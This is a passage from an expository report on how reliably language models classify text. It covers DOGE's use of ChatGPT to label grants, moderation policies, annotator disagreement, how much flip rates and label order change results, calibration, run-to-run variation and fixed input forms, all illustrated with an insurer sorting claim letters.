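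Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings, and about 1,477 grants ended up on DOGE's cancellation lists. DOGE spared only about 40 of the Biden-era grants, so it may have used the labels more to justify the cancellations than to choose which grants to cancel. McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, asked DOGE to keep grants whose explanation showed no DEI component. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

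Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, and Cavanaugh defended the spreadsheet descriptions as thorough. According to PBS, the government argued in court that ChatGPT, rather than the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge McMahon rejected this argument and ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. A more accurate classifier would probably not have changed the ruling, because the judge objected to selecting grants by viewpoint, whether a person or ChatGPT did it.

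### Turning a judgement into a rule

DOGE never properly defined the judgement label, so neither case shows that a model can't apply one. A written policy with examples and edge cases can turn much of a judgement into a rule.

Nakamura and colleagues revised the instructions for labelling whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human labellers, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the humans. The labellers were rereading texts they had already labelled, so the gain on new texts could be smaller. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

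Content moderation is a larger test, because social media platforms write long policies about what users may post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and compared models' labels with their own. Given only Bluesky's label descriptions, which run to 242 words, models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the flagging and raised the F1 score by up to 25%.

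With the full policy of about 3,000 words, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on random posts and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 2.7% of these 1,000 posts broke the rules, so the scores depend on about 27 violations. Nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were acceptable to the annotators. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of the company that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

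For the best models, examples of past decisions worked about as well as written rules. Gemini scored 0.59 with typical examples of each label, but this cost nearly three times as much. Models flagged too many posts when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post being judged.

A policy is also easier to change than a trained classifier. Llama Guard, trained on its maker's list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Fine-tuning apparently left the model with a definition that the prompt could only partly replace.

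Some newer models are trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 80% to 83% for two of these on public tests. When OpenAI supplied several policies at once, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. Fully correct records are rarer than correct fields for the same reason. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, though an insurer using one would have to relabel the examples if it changed its definition.

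All these scores are relative to a particular policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) filtered public benchmarks for agreement with its developers' policy before ranking their safety classifier as the strongest specialised one. This fairly tests whether a model follows that policy, but a buyer with a different policy learns much less from the ranking.

Writing a good policy is also hard. A review cited in *Thomson* (2026) found at least one flaw in 77% of the guidelines it examined for human evaluation in language research. The flaws it checked for included ambiguous definitions and unaddressed edge cases.

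### When competent people still disagree

Even a detailed policy leaves some cases open. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between annotators on whether posts were safe and which labels applied, but many of those posts were easy. When two reviewers judged which of two models had decided better on posts the models had labelled differently under the full policy, kappa was only 0.27. In one case, one model had labelled a crude insult to Christianity as intolerance and the other as rude, and the reviewers disagreed on whether both answers were acceptable.

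Experienced moderators also overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case in which moderators, including automated ones, had made conflicting decisions. Trolling made up a larger share of the disputed cases, while spam and formatting violations made up a larger share of the undisputed ones. A plausible reason is that formatting is visible in the text, while trolling depends on the writer's intent. Language models did worse on the disputed cases.

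An operator can make labelers agree by giving them a mechanical rule, but the rule may measure the wrong thing. Before using ChatGPT, Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". Two people applying that list would agree perfectly, but the list would still be a poor definition of DEI.

A more honest approach is to report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all the ambiguous texts first as "no" and then as "yes":

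$$\frac{\text{clear yes}}{N} \le \text{share of yes labels} \le \frac{\text{clear yes} + \text{ambiguous}}{N}$$

If the 12 letters the adjusters disagreed on are the ambiguous ones, between 4% and 16% of the letters are suspicious. Likewise, a model that gives the right label on 85 of the 88 letters they agreed on is between 85% and 97% accurate, depending on how someone settles the other 12.

The range is only as reliable as the list of ambiguous cases. Having people read every text would defeat the purpose of using a model, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between several models to find texts that are likely to be ambiguous, then correct the result with a random sample that people have checked. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) also uses disagreement between models, to decide which cases experts should study when they revise a policy.

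Most disagreements about the insurer's claim type should end once it writes down whether a pipe burst by frost during a storm counts as water or storm. Either rule would work if its adjusters and answer key both follow it. People will still disagree about "suspicious" however long the policy gets. The insurer could treat a senior adjuster's decision as the right answer, much as Alipour and colleagues treat the last moderator's decision as final. It could then make a testable claim that the model gives the senior adjuster's label 95% of the time. But that claim would be about predicting one person's opinion, and the insurer would have to test the model again when that person retired.

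## How wording, label order and formatting change a classifier's answers

The insurer's fifth condition was that the classifier gives the same letter the same label when only the arrangement of the prompt changes. Good definitions of "water" and "storm" do not guarantee this, because the order of the labels, any worked examples and the punctuation between them can also influence the model's choice. Researchers measure the effect with the flip rate, the share of items whose predicted label changes when only the arrangement does.

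### How a prompt becomes a classifier

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of getting a label from a language model. In the first, software reads the model's probabilities for the next token and compares only the tokens that stand for labels. In the second, the model writes a reply and software searches it for a label. If the reply contains no label, or more than one, the item stays unlabelled.

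Constrained decoding with one-token labels amounts to the first method if the software always takes the most likely token.

With either method, the label can depend on where each option stands in the list. Suppose a pipe burst during a storm, and the letter alone would lead the model to favour "water" over "storm" by 52 to 48. Suppose also that the model multiplies the odds of whichever label comes first by 1.2. With "water" first, its probability is 57% and the letter becomes a water claim. With "storm" first, the probability of "water" falls to 47% and the letter becomes a storm claim. A letter that favours "water" by 95 to 5 gets the same label in both orders. If *e* is the odds from the letter alone and *b* is the bonus for coming first, the label flips when

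$$\frac{1}{b} < e < b$$

For a bonus of 1.2, that covers every letter for which the model's own probability of "water" lies between about 45% and 55%.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, measured how an option's position and name affect the answers of Laya, a small model built to answer multiple-choice questions. They gave it options with identical descriptions, so that only the position and name differed. With 12 options, a model unaffected by position would give each position 8.3%. Laya gave the highest-scoring position 18% and the lowest 4%. It also scored some names higher than others.

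Field names can also affect the answer. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a field's name comes before its value in a JSON record, so the model's choice of value depends on the name. If an engineer renames "claim_type" to "cause", the mask still permits the same six labels, but their probabilities can change.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the reason inside small models of up to 4 billion parameters. An image classifier tends to move pictures of the same class closer together as it processes them. The language models did the opposite with prompts of the same meaning, whose internal representations moved further apart from layer to layer. If **h**₀ and **h**₁ are the representations of two such prompts and π is the probability of the next token, then approximately

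$$|\log \pi(\mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(\mathbf{h}_0)| \le \lVert \nabla \log \pi(\mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert$$

A large distance allows different answers but doesn't prove that they occur. An intervention by Liu and Chu provides better evidence. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the outputs became less sensitive to the prompt.

### The early findings

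*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) recounts the first results. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues found that models learning a task from examples in the prompt were biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples, appeared near the end, or were common words. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

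At first, larger models were no steadier than smaller ones when prompts were reworded. Sadrieh cites a comparison of paraphrased prompts in which the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Its results varied slightly more than those of the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Ten models on a five-level scale

The problem has not gone away in newer models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten models in June 2026 on 200 sentences from film reviews. Each model had to rate a sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) after seeing 25 rated examples. The researchers then made three changes that leave the task the same:

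- They reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, in both the instructions and the examples.
- They put the examples in four different orders.
- They placed the examples before the sentence, after it, or half on each side.

The first three columns of figures show flip rates with the software always choosing the most likely token. The last two columns are for a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of token.

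| Model | Numbers reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt run twice (0.7) | Numbers reversed (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
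| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |

Wang and colleagues stress that all 30 combinations of model and change were significantly unstable. But a single flip in 200 sentences would have been enough to pass their test, so the sizes of the effects are more informative. Reversing the numbers changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the labels. The other two changes produced higher rates partly because they compare three or four arrangements, and any difference among them counts as a flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5's flip rate of 61.5% is still remarkable, and its accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the sentence.

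Some of these flips would have happened even if the prompt had not changed. At temperature 0.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% of its labels when it received the same prompt twice. For six of the ten models, reversing the numbers caused significantly more flips than repeating the prompt did. For the other four (both DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3), the two rates were too close to tell apart. Those four also generated the most hidden text before their one-digit answer, averaging between 156 and 512 tokens, which may be the source of the extra variation. Wang and colleagues did not repeat identical prompts in the first part of the experiment because they assumed that a model that always takes the most likely token is fully repeatable. Hosted models can still vary at that setting, so the first three columns probably include some noise too.

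Reversing the numbers is also a more drastic change than most operators would make. People usually give good films high scores, and a model that has learned this convention must override it when 5 means very negative. An insurer that moves "storm" above "water" in a list of labels changes only their order, not their meanings.

Wang and colleagues tested word labels on the smaller model Qwen3-8B and report that label-order flips rose by 59.5 points while accuracy improved by 1.3. That would be alarming for the insurer, whose labels are words, but the result needs checking first. The increase may come from the step that translates reversed answers back to the original scale. This step is correct for numbers, but with words it would turn a consistent "positive" into a flip.

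### How much of the effect comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that earlier studies blamed models for variation caused by rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 prompt wordings. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when software compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When the models answered freely and another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

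The defence is convincing for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. Human markers checked the replies to 300 of the questions under all 12 prompts, and 27% of those questions were answered correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share was nearly half.

Averages hide this because gains and losses cancel out. Two prompts that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of the items, if they make their mistakes on different ones. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) therefore scores each question *x* by its self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts *i* and *j* produce the same answer:

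$$\text{self-consistency}(x) = \Pr_{i,j}\left[\text{answer}_i(x) = \text{answer}_j(x)\right]$$

In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, there was usually no prompt that was best or worst for every item. On average, the interaction between wording and item accounted for 54% of the variability. An insurer therefore can't find one wording that makes the classifier's answers stable for every letter.

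Hua and colleagues' defence is also little help when a pipeline needs rigid output. Their judge could accept "the pipe gave way" as "water", but the insurer's payment system can't. If the model writes freely and software looks for the label, a correct answer in the wrong words still fails the insurer, even if marking it wrong would be an unfair test of the model's knowledge. Constrained decoding prevents that failure, but if the model has to answer at once, the mask picks a label by comparing label probabilities, the scoring method under which Gemma 2's results ranged from 25% to 90%.

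Pecher and colleagues explain that this comparison can go badly wrong when the prompt gives a text without stating the task or listing the labels, as in many studies of sensitivity. The model then spreads nearly all its probability over other ways of continuing the text. The labels share the tiny remainder, and the software picks whichever label has slightly more of it.

Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten clear prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels, using open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the clear ones. Adding two examples of each label helped most consistently. Clear instructions alone were not always enough, and on a news classification task they sometimes did worse than the minimal prompts.

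This fits one of Wang and colleagues' results. When they removed the description of the scale from Qwen3-8B's prompt, only the examples showed that 1 was good and 5 was bad, and flips from reversing the numbers rose by 48.8 points. But the ten-model comparison used a full description and 25 examples, so underspecification can't explain the flips there.

### Difficulty and ordered labels

Khan and L found much lower flip rates when they tested Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, in November 2026. They presented each question with its options in every rotation. The model changed its answer on 0.9% of 106 sentiment questions, 2.4% of 82 hardware faults and none of 58 support tickets.

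These questions were easy by design. Another language model wrote them, then labeled them again without seeing the intended label, and Khan and L discarded every question where the two labels differed. That removes most borderline cases, which are the ones likely to flip. The sets are also small, and zero flips in 58 tickets is compatible with a true flip rate of about 5%.

The film reviews were harder, and their labels form a scale where "negative" and "very negative" are close together. Questions with unordered answers can show whether high flip rates require such a scale. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options in two sets of four-option questions: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and the easier ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

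| Model | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: flip rate | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

A model can therefore flip often even when the labels don't form an ordered scale. All four models flipped much more on the harder set. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports the same pattern across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, where the flip rate tracked accuracy and the model's uncertainty.

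Part of the link is arithmetic. If an item gets different labels in two orders, at least one of them is wrong. With *K* orders and an average accuracy of *a* across them,

$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1 - a)$$

Gemma 4 answered three-option sentiment questions with 99.4% accuracy, so its flip rate could be at most 1.8%. Flip rates can be much higher on the five-level film reviews. When Wang and colleagues merged the five levels into two and dropped the neutral items, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on film and business reviews rose by 43.9 points, so it had been at most about 56%. The same change lowered every flip rate by at least 17 points.

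Difficulty probably explains most of the gap between the two studies, though reversing the meaning of the numbers may explain some of it. No experiment has varied the kind of scale while holding difficulty constant, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The insurer's claim types are unordered, and most letters about burst pipes and stolen bicycles are easy to classify, so the insurer's flip rate should be closer to Gemma 4's than to the rates on film reviews, except on letters like the one about the pipe that burst in a storm.

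### Calibration

If a model favours some labels regardless of the letter, software can estimate the preference and divide it out. Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration does this with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A". Any preference the model shows for that input must come from the prompt and the label names. Suppose the insurer's model gives these probabilities, with the other three labels at zero for simplicity:

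| Label | Input "N/A" | Claimant's letter | Letter ÷ "N/A" | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 27% |
| storm | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 53% |
| fire | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 20% |

Compared with an empty input, the letter raised the probability of "storm" and slightly lowered that of "water", so calibration changes the label to "storm".

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank letter should make every label equally likely. If half of all claims are water claims, the model's preference for "water" may be useful, and removing it could lower accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised label-order flips by 3.3 points. PriDe, which estimates the preference for each position by reordering the options on a small sample, raised accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised flips by 0.7 points. Pecher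 and colleagues had better results with calibration, which helped their small models almost as much as examples did, though combining calibration with examples added little.

Many insurers could not use calibration anyway, because it needs the probability of every label, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities. The remaining method is to change the order of the options and ask the model again.

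### Averaging over label orders

Six labels can stand in 720 different orders. Rotating the list, so that the first label moves to the end each time, needs only six and still puts every label in every position once. Suppose the score of label *i* in rotation *r* is the sum of the evidence in the letter, a preference for the label's name and a bonus for its position:

$$s_i(r) = e_i + n_i + b_{\text{position of } i \text{ in } r}$$

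Averaged over all *K* rotations, this becomes

$$\bar{s}_i = e_i + n_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k$$

The last term is the same for every label, so position no longer affects which label wins. The preference for the label's name remains and needs separate calibration. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a study that used both corrections on two tasks with 20 options each. Flip rates fell from 33% to 14% and 18%, but this required running the model 20 times per item.

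The remaining flips show that the simple sum is not quite right. A position bonus can depend on the text, and then it doesn't cancel. Averaging can also make a model consistently wrong. *Bits or permutations?* mentions a finding that combining each order with its reverse reduced flips partly by making the model choose the same wrong option each time. Khan and L found that a vote over all the orders they tried raised Laya's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% and took about four times the computing.

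Other changes to the procedure helped some models. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU rose by 7.3 points and its flip rate fell by 7.2 when Hanna and Feng told it to reason before answering. Llama 3.1 8B also became more accurate but flipped about as often as before. With Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues had the most success when they showed it one reference passage for each level of the scale and asked which was closest to the new text. This lowered the label-order flip rate by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7. Each answer is a majority vote over five calls, and the voting may account for part of the improvement.

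An engineer can also design a classifier so that label order doesn't affect its answers. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) presents a classifier that receives the labels without their positions. Reordering the list therefore provably leaves every score unchanged, just as a mask provably keeps the output on the list. The classifier easily beat a prompted 1-billion-parameter Llama model on most tasks, although Llama did better after training on the same data. Khan and L retrained Laya so that all options started at the same position and the model processed each one separately, which cut its flip rate from 25.8% to 0.5%. If such a model were accurate enough, the insurer could use it for the claim type, but would need another method to extract the date and the amount.

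### Asking about many letters at once

A manager at the insurer might paste a month's letters into one prompt and ask which cause was most common. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested this kind of question on 15 models. Each prompt contained 2,000 short texts, 55% with one label and 45% with the other. The model had to name the more common label. Two models had already labelled every text correctly when given it alone.

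Changing the order of the texts shifted every model's accuracy by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst order, and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models usually did best when all the texts with the majority label came first. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of these traces, the model mainly discussed texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. A model that judged by the first 200 texts alone would always be right when the texts with the majority label came first and always wrong when they came last.

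These gaps are somewhat inflated, because each order had at most ten runs per sample of texts and the researchers picked the best and worst orders afterwards. Chen and colleagues also asked for a single answer about the whole set rather than a label for each text, so their results don't show how often a letter's label would change if the insurer classified 20 letters in one prompt. The insurer can still answer the manager's question easily by having the pipeline label each letter separately and using ordinary software to count the labels.

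### Freezing the configuration

The insurer can avoid most of these flips by keeping its configuration fixed, including the label order, examples, field names and spacing. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) counts the prompt as part of the classifier, so by its definition the same model with a different list order is a different classifier.

Freezing the pipeline is enough to support a claim about its average accuracy. If the frozen pipeline correctly labels 95% of a representative sample of letters, that is good evidence that it will be as accurate on similar letters, within the sample's margin of error. This holds even though another label order would have produced different mistakes.

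However, if a colleague later changes the prompt and a share *f* of the labels flip, the tested accuracy *A* no longer applies. The new accuracy *A′* can be anywhere in the range

$$A - f \le A' \le A + f$$

If a change that looks purely cosmetic altered 8.5% of the insurer's classifications, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the film reviews, accuracy could fall from 95% to 86.5%. It might also rise or stay the same, and the insurer can only find out by testing again. The insurer also shouldn't try many orders on its test letters and report the best score, because part of the best order's lead will be luck. Testing that order on a fresh set of letters would give a fairer figure.

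Freezing the option order also leaves the model's position bias in place. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images, using software that always sorted the options the same way, so the order in which a user listed them no longer mattered. But accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 87.5% across rotations of the sorted list, so the model still favoured some positions.

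The frozen label order decides how borderline letters are classified. Suppose 3% of the insurer's letters would be labelled storm claims if "storm" came first and water claims otherwise. Once the order is frozen, each of these letters gets the same label every time, so the records show no instability. If storm claims have a higher excess, some claimants pay more because of the order in which an engineer listed the labels. The insurer would have trouble giving an honest reason for such a decision that relates to the claim itself.

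Rewriting the prompt may not help with ambiguous items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared three levels of detail in prompts for models that grade answers. Overall accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8%, while accuracy on ambiguous items was 62% to 66%.

The insurer can at least find the borderline letters by running its test set in several orders before it settles on one. Two random orders revealed only 56% of Laya's unstable items with five options and 48% with 12, while four orders revealed 92% and 82%. These letters deserve attention because Laya was only 41.6% accurate on the questions that flipped, compared with 78.6% on the rest. Low-confidence answers also flipped more often. The flip rate was 54% in the third of questions with the lowest confidence and 8% in the third with the highest, so confidence could help the insurer choose which letters to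 send to a person.

### Identical requests with different answers

Even a frozen configuration can give the same letter different labels on different days. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time, but the probabilities can vary slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions.

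Rounding alone would not matter if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. A letter's probability can thus depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that a provider may send successive requests to different hardware. It recorded how GPT-4.1's probabilities fluctuated over two weeks for the one-letter prompt "x".

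These fluctuations again mainly affect borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of hardware and found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant for those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A clear-cut water claim should get the same label every time, while the letter about the pipe and the storm might not.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on a task much like the insurer's. The model read consumers' complaints about financial companies and chose one of three remedies: no action, an action without payment, or a payment. Priest later reran identical texts at temperature zero, and 97.2% of the decisions matched. At that rate, 28 of 1,000 letters would get a different label on a second run.

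An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can remove this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that produces identical outputs regardless of the batch, though it has drawbacks. A customer of a hosted model normally has to accept the variation and account for it in testing, for instance by running each test letter more than once.

### When the provider changes the model

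A hosted model can also change more permanently. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and returns a code called a system fingerprint to help customers notice changes on its side. The insurer should request a specific model version where the provider offers one, and record the fingerprint with each claim.

It can also check for changes itself by regularly rerunning a fixed set of letters. If about 3% of the labels normally differ between runs and one day 9% do, something has probably changed, even if the provider has announced nothing. Priest used this kind of check and found that the average remedy had not shifted between the two dates.

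When a provider retires a version, the insurer has to move to a new one, and a prompt that suited the old model may not suit its replacement. Wang and colleagues combined the prompt settings that had given Qwen3-8B the best accuracy and used them with three other models. With those settings, all three were 2.3 to 9.6 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B. Ministral 3 8B's label-order flip rate was 17.1 points higher than Qwen3-8B's, and Gemma 3 12B's was 6.8 points lower. The insurer therefore has to repeat both its accuracy test and its search for unstable letters when it changes models. With an open-weight model, it can choose when to switch.

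### Wording that the insurer does not control

The claimant's letter is also part of the prompt, and the insurer cannot control how people write. To measure how much this matters, Priest's main experiment had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social backgrounds, with instructions to keep every fact.

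In a test on 1,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini made different payment decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints had at least one version that led to a payment and one that did not. Styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier writers did slightly better on average, but no difference in payment rates between groups reached half a percentage point.

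The rewriting itself explains some of the disagreement. Two other models checked a sample of the rewritten versions for changed facts that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%. After Priest excluded every version that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Run-to-run variation probably explains some of the disagreement too, since GPT-4o-mini did not always make the same decision on identical text.

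Priest also tried to remove the differences by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before deciding. This nearly eliminated the average gaps in its decisions linked to education and social background, but it did not make decisions on individual complaints measurably more stable. A majority vote over three standard styles lowered the share of conflicting payment decisions from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

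## What a fixed input format excludes and what a free-text field lets back in

Claimants choose both the topic and the wording of their letters. One may write about a damaged cargo ship and another about last year's premium, but the insurer's sixth condition requires the letters that reach the model to stay within the domain. The simplest way to meet this condition is to restrict what people can send.

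### Four degrees of closure

Suppose an online form with only menus replaces the letter. The claimant picks one of six causes and one of eight rooms, says whether they own, rent or let the property, and says whether the damage is still spreading. These menus allow 6 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 288 different forms, so the insurer can run the model on all of them and have an adjuster check every answer. Inputs this restricted allow the strongest competence claim, but they also make a language model least necessary, because the insurer could store the approved answers in a table and stop running the model. Using the table would also end the variation between runs.

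Adding a date within the past year and an amount of up to $100,000 in whole dollars raises the number of forms to about 10 billion. Nobody can check them all, but software can reject any value outside its range, and testers can concentrate on the limits, such as the largest amount or the first day of cover. These ranges work like the numerical bands for rain and fog in a vehicle's domain.

Accepting one kind of document, such as plumbers' invoices, gives the insurer no such ranges, and two invoices can still differ in ways that affect a model's accuracy. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, including invoices and letters, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Models that had learned the categories from page images alone lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on pages from other sources,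 while models that used the text lost 3 to 4.

A free-text box excludes almost nothing. If people can type about 90 different characters, a 500-character box allows roughly 90⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁷⁷ texts.

| Input | Possible inputs | What the insurer can establish before use |
|---|---|---|
| Menus only | 288 | The answer to every possible form |
| Menus, a date and an amount | About 10 billion | Every value is within its range |
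| A plumber's invoice | No practical limit | The file has the right format and size |
| 500 characters of free text | About 10⁹⁷⁷ | The text is short enough |

Now suppose the insurer keeps the menus, the date and the amount, and adds an optional box labelled "Tell us what happened". If the model reads the whole form, the number of possible inputs rises from 10¹⁰ to about 10⁹⁸⁷, because the box can hold any short letter. The menus may show a water claim for a kitchen while the text describes a ship's cargo, gives a different date or includes an instruction to approve payment. The typed fields don't prevent this, because the model uses its whole input to choose a label.

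The insurer can keep the benefit of the typed fields by restricting what reads the box. If ordinary code determines the next action from the menu selections, and only an adjuster reads the text, the text cannot change the automatic part of the record. The model could also read the box for one purpose, such as flagging possible injuries, and only that flag would then depend on free text.

A closed form also shifts the forced choice to the claimant. Someone whose garden wall collapsed has to pick one of eight rooms, and the owner of the cargo ship can submit a valid form by selecting "water" and "kitchen".

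### Inputs that fit none of the labels

An insurer that still accepts letters will receive some that fit none of its labels. A complaint about a premium, for example, is not a claim, so even "other" is the wrong label. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the closed set assumption behind most classifiers, that the classes in the training and test data are the only ones that exist. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a picture as a horse.

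In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort messages into the 75 request types of one app. It classified 96.8% of that app's messages correctly. They also tested it on messages for a second app, which had 75 different request types. RoBERTa could output only the first app's labels, so it gave every one of these messages a valid but wrong label.

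A model can be confident in a label even when none of the labels fits. The probabilities of six labels add up to one, so the highest is at least 1/6 even for a cake recipe, and it is often much higher. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to each option on a list, after removing every correct option. Their average confidence in the option they chose was still between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that removing the right answer barely lowered confidence in models that answer questions about videos. An insurer that watched only for low confidence would probably miss many letters that fit none of the labels.

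The obvious fix is to add a label such as "none of these", which works better when the other labels look implausible. In the first of these two studies, the models chose "none of the above" for at least 93% of the lists whose options were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but for only 7% to 37% of the lists in a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. Likewise, a cake recipe should be easy to recognise as not being a claim, but a letter about a burst pipe that another company insures looks much more like it belongs under one of the other labels.

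In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from ten-option mathematics questions. Their prompt told the model to abstain if no option was valid and set a penalty for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. Weak mathematical ability explains little of this, since the rates were 10.2% and 19.4% on questions the models had previously answered correctly in every run.

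The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash could reliably solve, it chose wrong answers 9.1% of the time when the prompt included the instruction about invalid options and 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference. The insurer should therefore state in its prompt that some letters fit no label.

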